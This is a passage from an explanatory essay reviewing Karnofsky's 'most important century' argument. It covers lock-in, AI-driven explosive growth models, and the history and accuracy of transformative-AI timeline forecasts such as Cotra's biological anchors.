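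Karnofsky's last complaint was that objections like MacAskill's are too general. Some people, at some time, presumably do live in the most important century, and he thought reasoning that would lead even them to deny it must be suspect. But people who reasoned this way in every century would be wrong only once. The reasoning is therefore very reliable, but it is a bad way to avoid disasters, which is why both men ended up caring so much about what the evidence on AI showed.

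MacAskill has since moved a long way towards Karnofsky's view. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had been informally comparing two ways of predicting the world since 2017. One was to expect broad trends to continue, and the other was to work out what was driving events. The second had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI, and he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He wished he had kept a more formal record, so his comparison is weak evidence about forecasting methods in general. The progress in AI is much stronger evidence, and it bears directly on the first step of Karnofsky's thesis, but only a little on whether anything will last for billions of years.

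### Digital people and lock-in

For that, Karnofsky needed the idea of lock-in, a state in which a society's rulers or values become fixed for a very long time. Many emperors must have wanted this, but none achieved it.

He used digital people to show how it might become possible. Anyone running the software could copy them, speed them up, slow them down or restore them to an earlier state. They might live without disease or poverty. But whoever controlled the computers would control everything in the virtual world, and could program it to reset whenever, for example, a particular religion gained or lost dominance.

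In November 2021, Karnofsky admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that this was one of the less developed parts of the series. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". It had no in-depth report to support it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

He then tried to strengthen the argument a little by asking why past rulers had failed. They died, and new generations with other ideas replaced their supporters. They couldn't watch everyone, and droughts or shortages upset their plans. Advanced enough technology might remove each of these obstacles. A digital ruler wouldn't age and could staff the police with copies of itself. It could also store many copies of anything important and use them to reverse any change.

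War is harder to get rid of. The blog Overcoming Bias had objected that competition between societies would keep the world changing. Karnofsky agreed that it might, but listed ways the competition could end: the first country to build PASTA might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology, the great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. He added that even endless competition could have a predictable result, a galaxy full of beings that do little except work and fight for resources.

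The remaining possibility was a future that stays free and unpredictable. Karnofsky thought this century could still be the most important one in that case, because it would be when people escaped the other two outcomes. This makes the thesis very difficult to refute. Permanent dictatorship, permanent competition and permanent freedom would all support it as long as this century decides between them, which is what he had to show.

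He argued more convincingly that a free society can become locked in at any time but a locked-in one stays that way, so over a long enough period the odds favour lock-in. Like the chart of the galaxy, though, this is only a reason to expect something eventually. The timing depends entirely on the forecast that AI will compress centuries of progress into a few years.

Karnofsky thought most of the spirit of the series would survive without lock-in, because the present would still be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something else. That is still a large claim, but it is much smaller than the one about billions of years, since later generations could undo whatever people did now.

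Other researchers later did much of the missing work. Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote a long report, *AGI and Lock-in*, which MacAskill drew on for Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The scenario he takes from it does not require digital people. A dominant government trains an AI to enforce a constitution, stores copies of it in several places, and reloads the original from time to time to check that its successors still have the same aims.

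The scenario is more convincing than a virtual world that resets itself, because it relies on machines that companies are already trying to build. But it assumes that somebody can give an AI the intended aims and verify that it has kept them. MacAskill wasn't confident that anything like this would happen. He estimated that events this century would remove only about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future will be.

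### Jokes, diagrams and an aeroplane

Karnofsky worked hard to make the series clear to lay readers. Volunteers read his drafts and told him which parts they couldn't understand. Each post includes a small diagram of the whole argument, from today's world through transformative AI to a galaxy-wide civilisation, so that readers can see where they are in it. The post on the burden of proof has a table listing each reason for doubt, the report that addresses it and Karnofsky's conclusion, so readers can skip to the doubts they have.

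Karnofsky mostly uses jokes to voice the reader's disbelief. Right after the chart of the galaxy, he writes "??? That's crazy!" Elsewhere on Cold Takes, a two-row table gives "Woohoo" as the right reaction to a possible billion-dollar company, and sitting down and feeling slightly sick as the right reaction to the most important century. The table is funny, but he seriously wanted people to be worried and careful instead of excited.

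The best-known image is an animation of the view from an aeroplane speeding down a runway. The passengers discuss how to make their seatbelts comfortable, enjoy watching the white lines go by and argue about whose fault the noise is. The comparison quickly shows why Karnofsky found ordinary news commentary so strange. But it also assumes what he was trying to prove, because everyone knows that an aeroplane speeding down a runway is about to take off. The image is easier to remember than his statement that he didn't know where the world was heading.

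Some readers disliked this style. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that announcing how crazy an idea sounds is an old way of disarming potential objectors, and that vivid details make a story feel more likely even though each detail makes it less likely. The critic's main complaint was that Karnofsky never defined importance in a way that would let anyone compare two centuries, so readers could agree with whichever version of the claim they found easiest to accept.

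Part of the dispute was about what Karnofsky had promised. He had described his general outlook as being open to strange possibilities while examining them "with as much rigor as possible". One commenter replied that this described how he thought about such questions, and was never a promise that his blog posts would read like academic papers. The critic answered that Karnofsky was getting both a reputation for rigour and the excuse that these were only blog posts.

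The commenter was right about the wording, but the complaint about vagueness is largely fair. Karnofsky wrote that he cared more about drawing attention to neglected issues than about whether the title was true, so it is hard to say what would refute it. He was more precise than the critic allowed when he broke the thesis into steps and put a number on each. Those numbers let a reader accept the first step, reject the third and see what difference it makes. Unfortunately, they appear more than halfway through the series, after the material on the galaxy and digital people has already shaped readers' impressions.

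## How AI that does research could speed up growth

Karnofsky singled out this century because he thought AI might restart an old feedback loop, in which new ideas support more people, who then have more ideas. Growth would keep speeding up, and progress that might otherwise take centuries could take a few years. He took most of the economics from his Open Philanthropy colleagues David Roodman and Tom Davidson.

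### The Duplicator

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky explains the loop with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that turns one Calvin into two identical Calvins. He supposes that anyone can use the machine to copy themselves as often as they like, at some cost, and that each copy starts with the original's memories and skills.

The machine would first relieve the shortage of people whose time is most in demand. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for her work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could pursue every experiment she has no time for. But Karnofsky was more interested in what happens when the copies' ideas pay for more copies.

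He illustrates this with two people who live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, so they end up with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 units, which can feed eight people. Those eight people have eight ideas. Good ideas are now harder to find, so each one multiplies the food by only 1.5, but there are more of them:

8 × 1.5^8 ≈ 205

Food grew fourfold in the first round and about 26-fold in the second, although each new idea added less. But growth speeds up only if ideas don't lose value too quickly. If each of the second round's eight ideas had added less than about 19% to the harvest, food would have grown more slowly than in the first round.

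Karnofsky thinks a loop like this drove economic growth for most of history, until the demographic transition of the late 19th century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. New ideas still raised output, but the extra output made people richer instead of increasing the population. The number of researchers kept rising, but only fast enough to keep growth steady, since each new idea took more effort to find. The Duplicator would restore the loop because it makes a trained adult in moments, while raising one takes about two decades.

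### PASTA

No such machine exists, but software is easy to copy. Karnofsky's series calls AI that automates research PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he explains that PASTA could be one system or many, and could be narrower than artificial general intelligence, since it wouldn't need to be good at tasks such as selling houses.

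He didn't expect anyone to build it in a single project. Companies might train some AI systems to write papers and others to design manufacturing processes. "Judge" systems could check the papers for errors and originality, and developers could use the results to train better writing systems. "Manager" systems could allocate the work. Eventually, these systems together might do all the research work that used to require people.

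PASTA could then design better chips and more efficient software, which would let people run more copies of it on the same budget. The AI of 2021 did not complete this loop because people still had to do essential parts of the work. Karnofsky thought it would be enough for PASTA to match people at making more PASTA. He didn't assume that it would redesign itself into something far more intelligent than humans.

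Karnofsky defines PASTA without specifying how much it would speed up science. Computers have already taken over calculations that once took up many scientists' working days, and growth did not jump. If people automate the rest of research just as gradually, they might reach PASTA without explosive growth along the way. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on the final stage of automation being different from all the earlier ones, because people stop limiting the pace of research only at that stage.

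### The mathematics of accelerating growth

An economy that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially. At 2% it doubles about every 35 years. In the feedback loop, the percentage itself rises as the economy gets bigger. The simplest version makes the growth rate proportional to output, Y. With a constant a, this gives

dY/dt = aY²

If output today is Y₀ and the growth rate today is g, the solution is

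Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − gt)

The bottom of this fraction reaches zero after 1/g years, when output becomes infinite. With g at 2%, that takes 50 years. After 25 years the economy has only doubled and is growing at 4% a year. After 40 years it is five times its original size and growing at 10%, and growth doesn't pass 30% until about year 47.

The date depends heavily on this assumption. Output would become infinite after 100 years if the growth rate rose with the square root of output instead.

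No one takes the infinity literally, since the world's matter and energy are finite. The equation also assumes that inventions spread around the world instantly, while real ones take years. Roodman, who worked through these models for Open Philanthropy, reads an infinite result as a sign that the model is being applied outside the conditions in which it works. Growth could still become extremely fast before that point.

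### Why today's growth can't last

Ordinary growth also leads to absurd results if it continues for long enough. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that 2% growth for another 8,200 years would multiply the economy by

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

For comparison, he estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy by dividing a high figure for its mass, 4.5 trillion times that of the sun, by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. The result is about 5.4 × 10^69, so each atom would have to support around six economies the size of today's.

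Some readers objected that people can get richer without using more material, for example by making better art. Karnofsky answered in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with deliberately extreme assumptions. He supposed that the best second of your life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that level in about 9,150 years, and 1,200 years later each of those people would need a year 20 billion times better still. He admitted that this doesn't prove such growth impossible, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects it, since growth at this pace is only a couple of centuries old.

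Growth must therefore slow down at some point, speed up until it hits a limit, or end in a collapse. The argument is convincing, but it gives little indication of when this will happen. The economy could grow at 2% a year for another thousand years and then level off. Karnofsky concluded from the calculation only that this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. To show that it might be the fastest of all, he needed a reason to expect growth to accelerate soon.

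### Twelve thousand years of growth

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The figure for 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. He fitted an equation in which growth tends to rise with output, while random shocks such as plagues and wars push it up or down. Projected forward from 2019, the equation gives a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years, for output becoming infinite.

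He also showed that fairly standard growth models behave this way if investment improves technology. For example, an economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Twice the workers, machines and skills produce twice as much, and better technology doubles that again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each stock triples from 2 to 6 and output grows ninefold (3 × 3), to 36. Technology has this extra effect because every factory can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a machine.

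This kind of projection has failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the trend in world population and jokingly predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate instead peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman's model also matched the last two centuries poorly. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of his simulations, so the model didn't predict the industrial revolution. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Davidson noted that models of this type imply growth of around 7% today, about twice the real figure. Roodman took his results as evidence that the economy is unstable and didn't treat 2047 as a forecast. When he added natural resources that growth used up, the explosion in his simulation turned into a crash.

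The ancient figures are also poor. Roodman quotes a standard source on historical populations: "[We] haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Ben Garfinkel, the critic of the classic AI risk arguments, devoted much of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* to whether anyone can reliably estimate past growth rates. He and Davidson disagreed about whether the data show growth accelerating before the industrial revolution.

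If they don't, history may consist of a few separate stages, with slow growth among foragers, somewhat faster growth after farming began, and much faster growth after industry. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* concedes that this would weaken the case. Karnofsky fell back on a 2000 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who extended the pattern to a next stage in which the economy might double every two weeks. But Karnofsky saw no strong reason for the stages to follow a pattern, and with so few of them, Hanson's figure is little better than a guess. On either reading, growth rates have risen enormously before, so 150 years of fairly steady growth can't rule out another rise.

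Some separate evidence suggests that more people produce more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had developed in isolation and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The chance of an exact match by luck is 1 in 120. However, the bigger regions probably also had more plants and animals worth domesticating.

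### What happens if machines replace workers

Davidson relied less on ancient history. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) summarises his long study for general readers. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year, which is ten times the current rate and would double the economy every two to three years. At that pace, electrifying Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years.

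He started with the models that economists use to explain steady growth since 1900 and changed one assumption. In these models, each extra machine adds less output than the last because people have to operate the machines. A billion new laptops would raise output, but after ten billion, nobody would be left to use another. An AI system that could do anything a person does with a laptop would remove this limit. Machines could then produce the wealth to build more machines, and many of the models predict explosive growth under this assumption.

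The prediction is strongest if AI does all the work in both research and production. If it does only one of them, Davidson found explosive growth for some realistic parameter values but not others. The prediction is therefore less certain for PASTA, which automates only research. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the same literature, conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not. Karnofsky thought automating research would be enough. PASTA could presumably invent the robots needed for production, but people or machines would still have to build them in huge numbers.

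In the main economic study behind the series, Davidson gave explosive growth by 2100 at least a 10% chance. To get this figure, he multiplied a more than 30% chance that good enough AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. His central estimate was about 25% in the summary and about 30% in the full Open Philanthropy report, and he called it unstable. He thought stagnation was more likely, at about 40%. In that scenario, the economy eventually takes around 50 years to double because a slowly growing population can't keep supplying ever more researchers.

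His colleague Ajeya Cotra was much more confident. She defined transformative AI by growth of roughly 20 to 30% a year, and gave it about an 80% chance by 2100. The two helped each other with their reports but gave very different answers to very similar questions. Readers of the series could easily have missed this disagreement if they assumed the research team's work all supported the same conclusion.

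This part of the case was much easier for outsiders to check than the 2016 posts, because Davidson set out his models and published reviews by other researchers. One reviewer, the economist Benjamin Jones, called the report balanced. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a later survey, also found that growth models often predict explosive growth by default if AI can do most or all tasks. The survey helps confirm that Davidson read the models correctly, but it adds little evidence that the models are right.

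Most economists did not expect such fast growth. In the best survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He replied that nobody had asked them about advanced AI, and that they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10.

### The last few tasks

Karnofsky came to see the need for full automation as the weakest point in the series. In a follow-up post, he asked what would happen if AI could do only 99% of what science requires. The remaining 1% could hold back everything else. For example, AI might be able to design experiments but not run them, or it might run them but have to wait for a regulator's permission.

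Suppose, for example, that a discovery takes 100 hours of human work, and AI does 99 of those hours instantly. The same people can now make 100 times as many discoveries, but this gain happens only once. More AI adds nothing after that, because people still have to do the remaining hour, and there are only so many people. To keep the loop going, AI must take over the last hour too, or the work must keep changing so that people do less and less of it.

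Karnofsky accepted the objection but answered that AI wouldn't need to automate the whole economy. It might be enough to automate progress in computers, solar panels, space probes, and robots for mining and manufacturing, since these could supply ever more energy, material and computing power. He admitted he hadn't shown how AI would do even this without hitting bottlenecks. His confidence that further study would support him came partly from conversations with people he considered well informed, as it had in 2016.

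The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since turned this objection into a detailed model. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". The classic example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a seal failed. Jones often points out that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) observes that few people who foresaw that in 1970 would have guessed that the American economy would keep growing at about 2% a year.

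Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have. Automation therefore raises growth by moving work from people to machines. It accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). But the work that remains with people limits the gain. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites Jones and Tonetti's estimates that AI will raise output by only 4% by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

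These numbers depend heavily on how fast automation spreads. In the pair's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor himself expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. Even 13% would be faster than any rate China sustained during its boom, which Davidson put at no more than 10% a year. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Both sides accept that weak links matter, and much of their disagreement is about how soon AI will overcome them. History supports Jones and Tonetti, but past computers are a poor guide to the machine Karnofsky was describing, which had no weak links left.

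### Harder ideas and slow experiments

Progress might get harder even if AI can do every research task. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much progress each increase in effort yields. Suppose better software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If their work then more than doubles the software's efficiency, the next doubling comes sooner. If it less than doubles it, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the explosion fizzles out.

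Researchers usually try to estimate this by checking whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort that went into them, a method described in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. One complication, which the title refers to, is that a thousand researchers working side by side for a day may achieve much less than one working for a thousand days, because some steps have to wait for others.

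*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may be only a minor obstacle, since it would be odd if millions of artificial researchers made a negligible difference. That is surely right about the first burst of progress, but a one-off increase in researchers doesn't keep growth accelerating. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes this point by comparing AI that becomes cheaper to run with a growing human population, since both allow more researchers. If AI systems become more capable but not cheaper, their number stays fixed, and in the paper's model progress can't even stay exponential.

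Davidson and colleagues add a second loop, in which higher output funds more research. In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, output goes to infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. The result shows that software might need little help from the rest of the economy once AI does all software research, but reaching that point is the hard part.

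Physical experiments may be harder to speed up. A drug trial can take years however clever the researcher is, and new computers need minerals that someone has to mine and transport. Davidson considered unforeseen bottlenecks of this kind one of the strongest objections, but gave them less than a 50% chance of preventing 30% growth, because he thought people would have huge incentives to remove them and a single country could go ahead even if others held back. This estimate deserves less weight than his work on the models because he had spent very little time on the question.

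### What the evidence shows in 2026

Mathematics now provides the best evidence that AI can produce important ideas. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for one year was four. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) had already noted in July that AI does some of this work without people.

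Using AI for this research is also cheap. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the computing needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its usual prices. This excludes the cost of training the model, but a company pays that once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. So in at least one science, more AI does lead to more ideas, which was speculative in 2021.

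Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI research because it needs no physical experiments and computers can check the proofs. Worthwhile questions may also run short. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warned that people are using up good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". If finding new questions remains slow, it will limit research even when AI speeds up the other steps.

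The loop could close soonest in AI research, where better ideas lead directly to better AI. Davidson and colleagues report that AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own research. But *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that many researchers still saw obstacles. A shortage of computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews. Both optimists and sceptics often expected AI to have more trouble choosing good ideas than carrying them out. The mathematical results give some reason to think this trouble is temporary, although solving a famous problem is different from deciding which problem to work on.

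The link from ideas to output is much weaker so far. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. No large economy is growing at anything close to 30%. This is consistent with Karnofsky's prediction, which was about AI that can do all of research, and Davidson didn't expect explosive growth before about 2040. But AI can make rapid progress in a science long before most people's incomes reflect it.

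More output also has to pay for more AI. Technology companies are building data centres quickly, but with money from their older businesses and from investors who expect large profits later. The loop will be more secure when AI's own earnings pay for the expansion.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links could delay the benefits of AI and bring its harms forward, because breaking a single link can do great damage. A system that was excellent at software but mediocre at everything else might barely affect growth, yet a criminal could use it to attack the financial system. Someone who doubts the growth explosion can therefore still take AI risk seriously, but has much less reason to believe that this century will determine the next billion years.

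## When such AI would arrive, and how the forecasts have held up

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Four posts in the 2021 series explain these figures to lay readers. The 2036 figure had hardly changed since 2016, when Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance within 20 years.

### Why impressive demonstrations are a poor guide

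Transformative AI is hard to forecast by extrapolating from AI's progress so far, because AI doesn't acquire abilities in the order that children do. Computers played chess better than any human by 1997, long before they could reliably tell a dog from a cat in a photograph. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky wrote that forecasting would be easier if AI passed a fourth-grade science exam one year, a fifth-grade exam some years later, and so on up to a PhD, because people could then extrapolate the trend. He thought AI might instead match insects first, then mice, then monkeys, in which case nobody would see it do any science until shortly before it could do all of it.

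Researchers also disagreed about how important existing results were. Karnofsky often heard one friend in the field call a new result huge while another called it minor, so he looked for an underlying trend he could measure. Water at 150°F isn't bubbling, but someone who knows that it started at 70° and boils at 212° can tell that it is approaching a boil. In January 2020 few people had COVID-19, but anyone who plotted the cases could see the risk of a global emergency. For AI, he hoped to use the size and cost of the models that people could afford to train.

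The comparison with water leaves out the hardest part of forecasting transformative AI, because water has a known boiling point and nobody knew how much computation such AI would take, or whether computation alone would be enough.

### Surveys and reference classes

Karnofsky thought the best survey was one of AI researchers published in 2017. Their answers implied about a 20% chance of such AI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, which is close to his own view. Alexander later joked in *Through a Glass Darkly* that nobody had predicted the AI revolution except the experts who were asked.

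However, the answers depended far too heavily on how the question was worded. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2061. The organisers asked other respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the median answer was about 2138. The median for automating AI research was about 2104, even though AI research is one of the tasks included in the 2061 forecast. Karnofsky concluded that the researchers hadn't thought very hard about the question. He considered the survey consistent with his forecast but perhaps not very informative.

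The 20% starting figure in Karnofsky's reply to MacAskill came from a report by Davidson, who used almost no information about the technology itself. The simplest version of his method applies Ord's rule for events that haven't happened yet to the years of AI research. After n years without success, it puts the chance of success in the next m years at m / (n + m + 1). The field began in 1956, so in 2021 the chance of success by 2036 would have been

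15 / (65 + 15 + 1) ≈ 19%

The rule has the flaw MacAskill pointed out, since it would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year. Davidson chose a lower starting chance by looking at other ambitious research projects. That gave central estimates of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

So someone who knew almost nothing about AI could get close to Karnofsky's 10% for 2036. Karnofsky's later figures were far above Davidson's, and most of the evidence for them came from a method called biological anchors.

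### Biological anchors

Cotra released her report in 2020 with a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*. She warned that her numbers were very much in flux, and she asked people not to post the report's key graphs on social media, partly because its conclusions didn't yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. A year later, Karnofsky based his forecast mainly on her numbers.

Ajeya Cotra asked when somebody would be able to afford the computation to train a single enormous model that could transform the world. She used the human brain to estimate how much computation that would take, because it is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. There is no single right way to count the computation that "trained" a brain, so she made six different estimates.

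The smallest estimate starts from one lifetime. According to a report by Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, a brain probably does between 10^13 and 10^17 arithmetic operations a second. If the true figure is 10^15, then a person who reaches the age of 32, which takes about 10^9 seconds, has used

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

That was only slightly more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which was plainly not transformative. Cotra raised the estimate to about 10^28, partly because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, but still gave it little weight.

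Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains the calculation behind the largest estimate, which covers all of evolution. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. If 10^20 of them were alive at any moment, and each did 10^5 operations a second, as a nematode worm might, the total is 10^41 operations.

The other four anchors are for a model that calculates about as fast as a brain. How much training it needs depends on its "horizon", roughly the time it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A gambler at a slot machine sees the result in a second, but someone who starts a company may wait ten years. A long task doesn't always need a long horizon. Karnofsky gave the example of a model that practises writing the next sentence of an essay a million times and can then write a whole essay one sentence at a time.

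| Anchor | What training must match | Operations, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model, with results in seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15–20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with results in minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with results in weeks to decades | 10^37 | 15–20% |
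| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a long horizon | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low. The operation counts come from a summary by Epoch AI, which differs from Astral Codex Ten on whether she gave the 20% to the short horizon or the long one.

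### One anchor worked through

For the medium horizon, Cotra assumed that a model would be about ten times less efficient than a brain and so would need 10^16 operations a second. At about ten operations for each parameter, it would have 10^15 parameters, several thousand times as many as GPT-3. The record of earlier models suggested that training one this big takes about 10^30 operations for every second of horizon. The middle of the medium range is about 30,000 seconds, or a little over eight hours, so training would take

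30,000 × 10^30 = 3 × 10^34 operations

A dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, so the training would have cost $3 × 10^17, far more than all the wealth in the world.

But Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the necessary computation every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve about every two and a half. If both take two and a half years, each halves ten times by 2045, and the cost drops to

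$3 × 10^17 / (2^10 × 2^10) ≈ $290 billion

She also expected companies to spend more, with the largest training run costing $1 billion in 2025 and the figure doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Doubling alone would take it to $1 trillion by 2045, but the limit would hold it to about $440 billion if the American economy grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020. On these assumptions, somebody could afford the training run by about 2045.

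This calculation uses a single value for the computation needed, whereas Cotra gave each anchor a wide range. For each year, she calculated the probability that someone could afford the required computation under each anchor, then took a weighted average across the anchors. The resulting probability is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

Her reviewers disagreed most about the horizon, which she also considered the largest source of uncertainty. Alexander tried out other assumptions on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, slowed the fall in prices and sped up the algorithms, and the median date moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes cancelled each other out, so the small shift is less reassuring than it seems.

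Karnofsky liked the method because every assumption was explicit, so people could dispute each one separately and test it over time. He suspected Cotra's dates were too late, but he gave slightly later ones because he thought such an extraordinary claim carried a burden of proof.

### Yudkowsky's criticism

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was hopeless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue from December 2021, he compared Cotra's report to a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec estimated that a brain does about 10^13 operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010, bringing human-level AI. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not appear.

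Yudkowsky argued that when such AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at any given level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the growth in computing power but knew almost nothing about the other two, and ignorance of either would ruin the forecast. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will do the same once they can build ships as big as the Moon.

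Yudkowsky also thought the direction of the error was predictable. Researchers look for the method that needs the fewest resources, and they keep learning, so a forecast based on what today's most brute-force method would require will probably be too late.

Cotra had allowed for better algorithms, but her rate implied only about a fifty-fold improvement between 2006 and 2021. In 2006 researchers had barely begun to train deep networks. Yudkowsky pointed out that if Cotra's rate were right, people could still have matched any AI system of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computing power.

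His weakest argument was "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 fits the rule exactly, but that doesn't identify an error in her reasoning. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years away. He also thought Moravec's forecast looked impressive next to most people's belief in 1988 that human-level AI was nowhere close.

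In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI by brute force. But he argued that if people could afford to do it that way by 2060, they would have had 40 years to find a cheaper way, so he would be at least mildly surprised if they hadn't built it by then. He could sympathise with anyone who put the chance of transformative AI at 10% to 50% by 2036, 25% to 75% by 2060, or a third to 90% by 2100.

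This argument supports the later figures well, if the brute-force method would work at all, but it does little to support the 50% ceiling for 2036. Showing that people could afford the expensive route by a certain date gives no reason to think they won't succeed much sooner. Karnofsky defended the ceiling mainly by saying that too many uncertain developments would have to happen within 15 years, which was his own judgement and relied little on the anchors.

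### Earlier dates

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She now thought short-horizon training might be enough, and progress had been surprisingly fast. She had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, so the new forecasts are partly for an easier milestone.

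In February 2026 Alexander reviewed the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He credited Cotra with coming close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when according to Epoch AI they became about three times as efficient each year. As a result, "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently people use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to about 140,000-fold and 600-fold growth, respectively.

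Cotra had written that she did very little research on this part of the model. She relied mostly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can't directly measure progress towards transformative AI as they can with a simple benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is still a lot of room for improvement.

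In 2025 John Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's 2023 version of the model and got a date of 2030. Yudkowsky was therefore right about the source and direction of the error. But the method was less hopeless than he thought, since correcting a few inputs brings it in line with many current forecasts. This only partly vindicates the method, because forecasters learned the right numbers by watching five years of progress, and nobody knows yet whether 2030 is correct.

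Others had seen the weakness before the data came in. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that such an elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong ones. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that she had used single values instead of ranges for the progress of algorithms and the price of computing, which he thought made the model overconfident.

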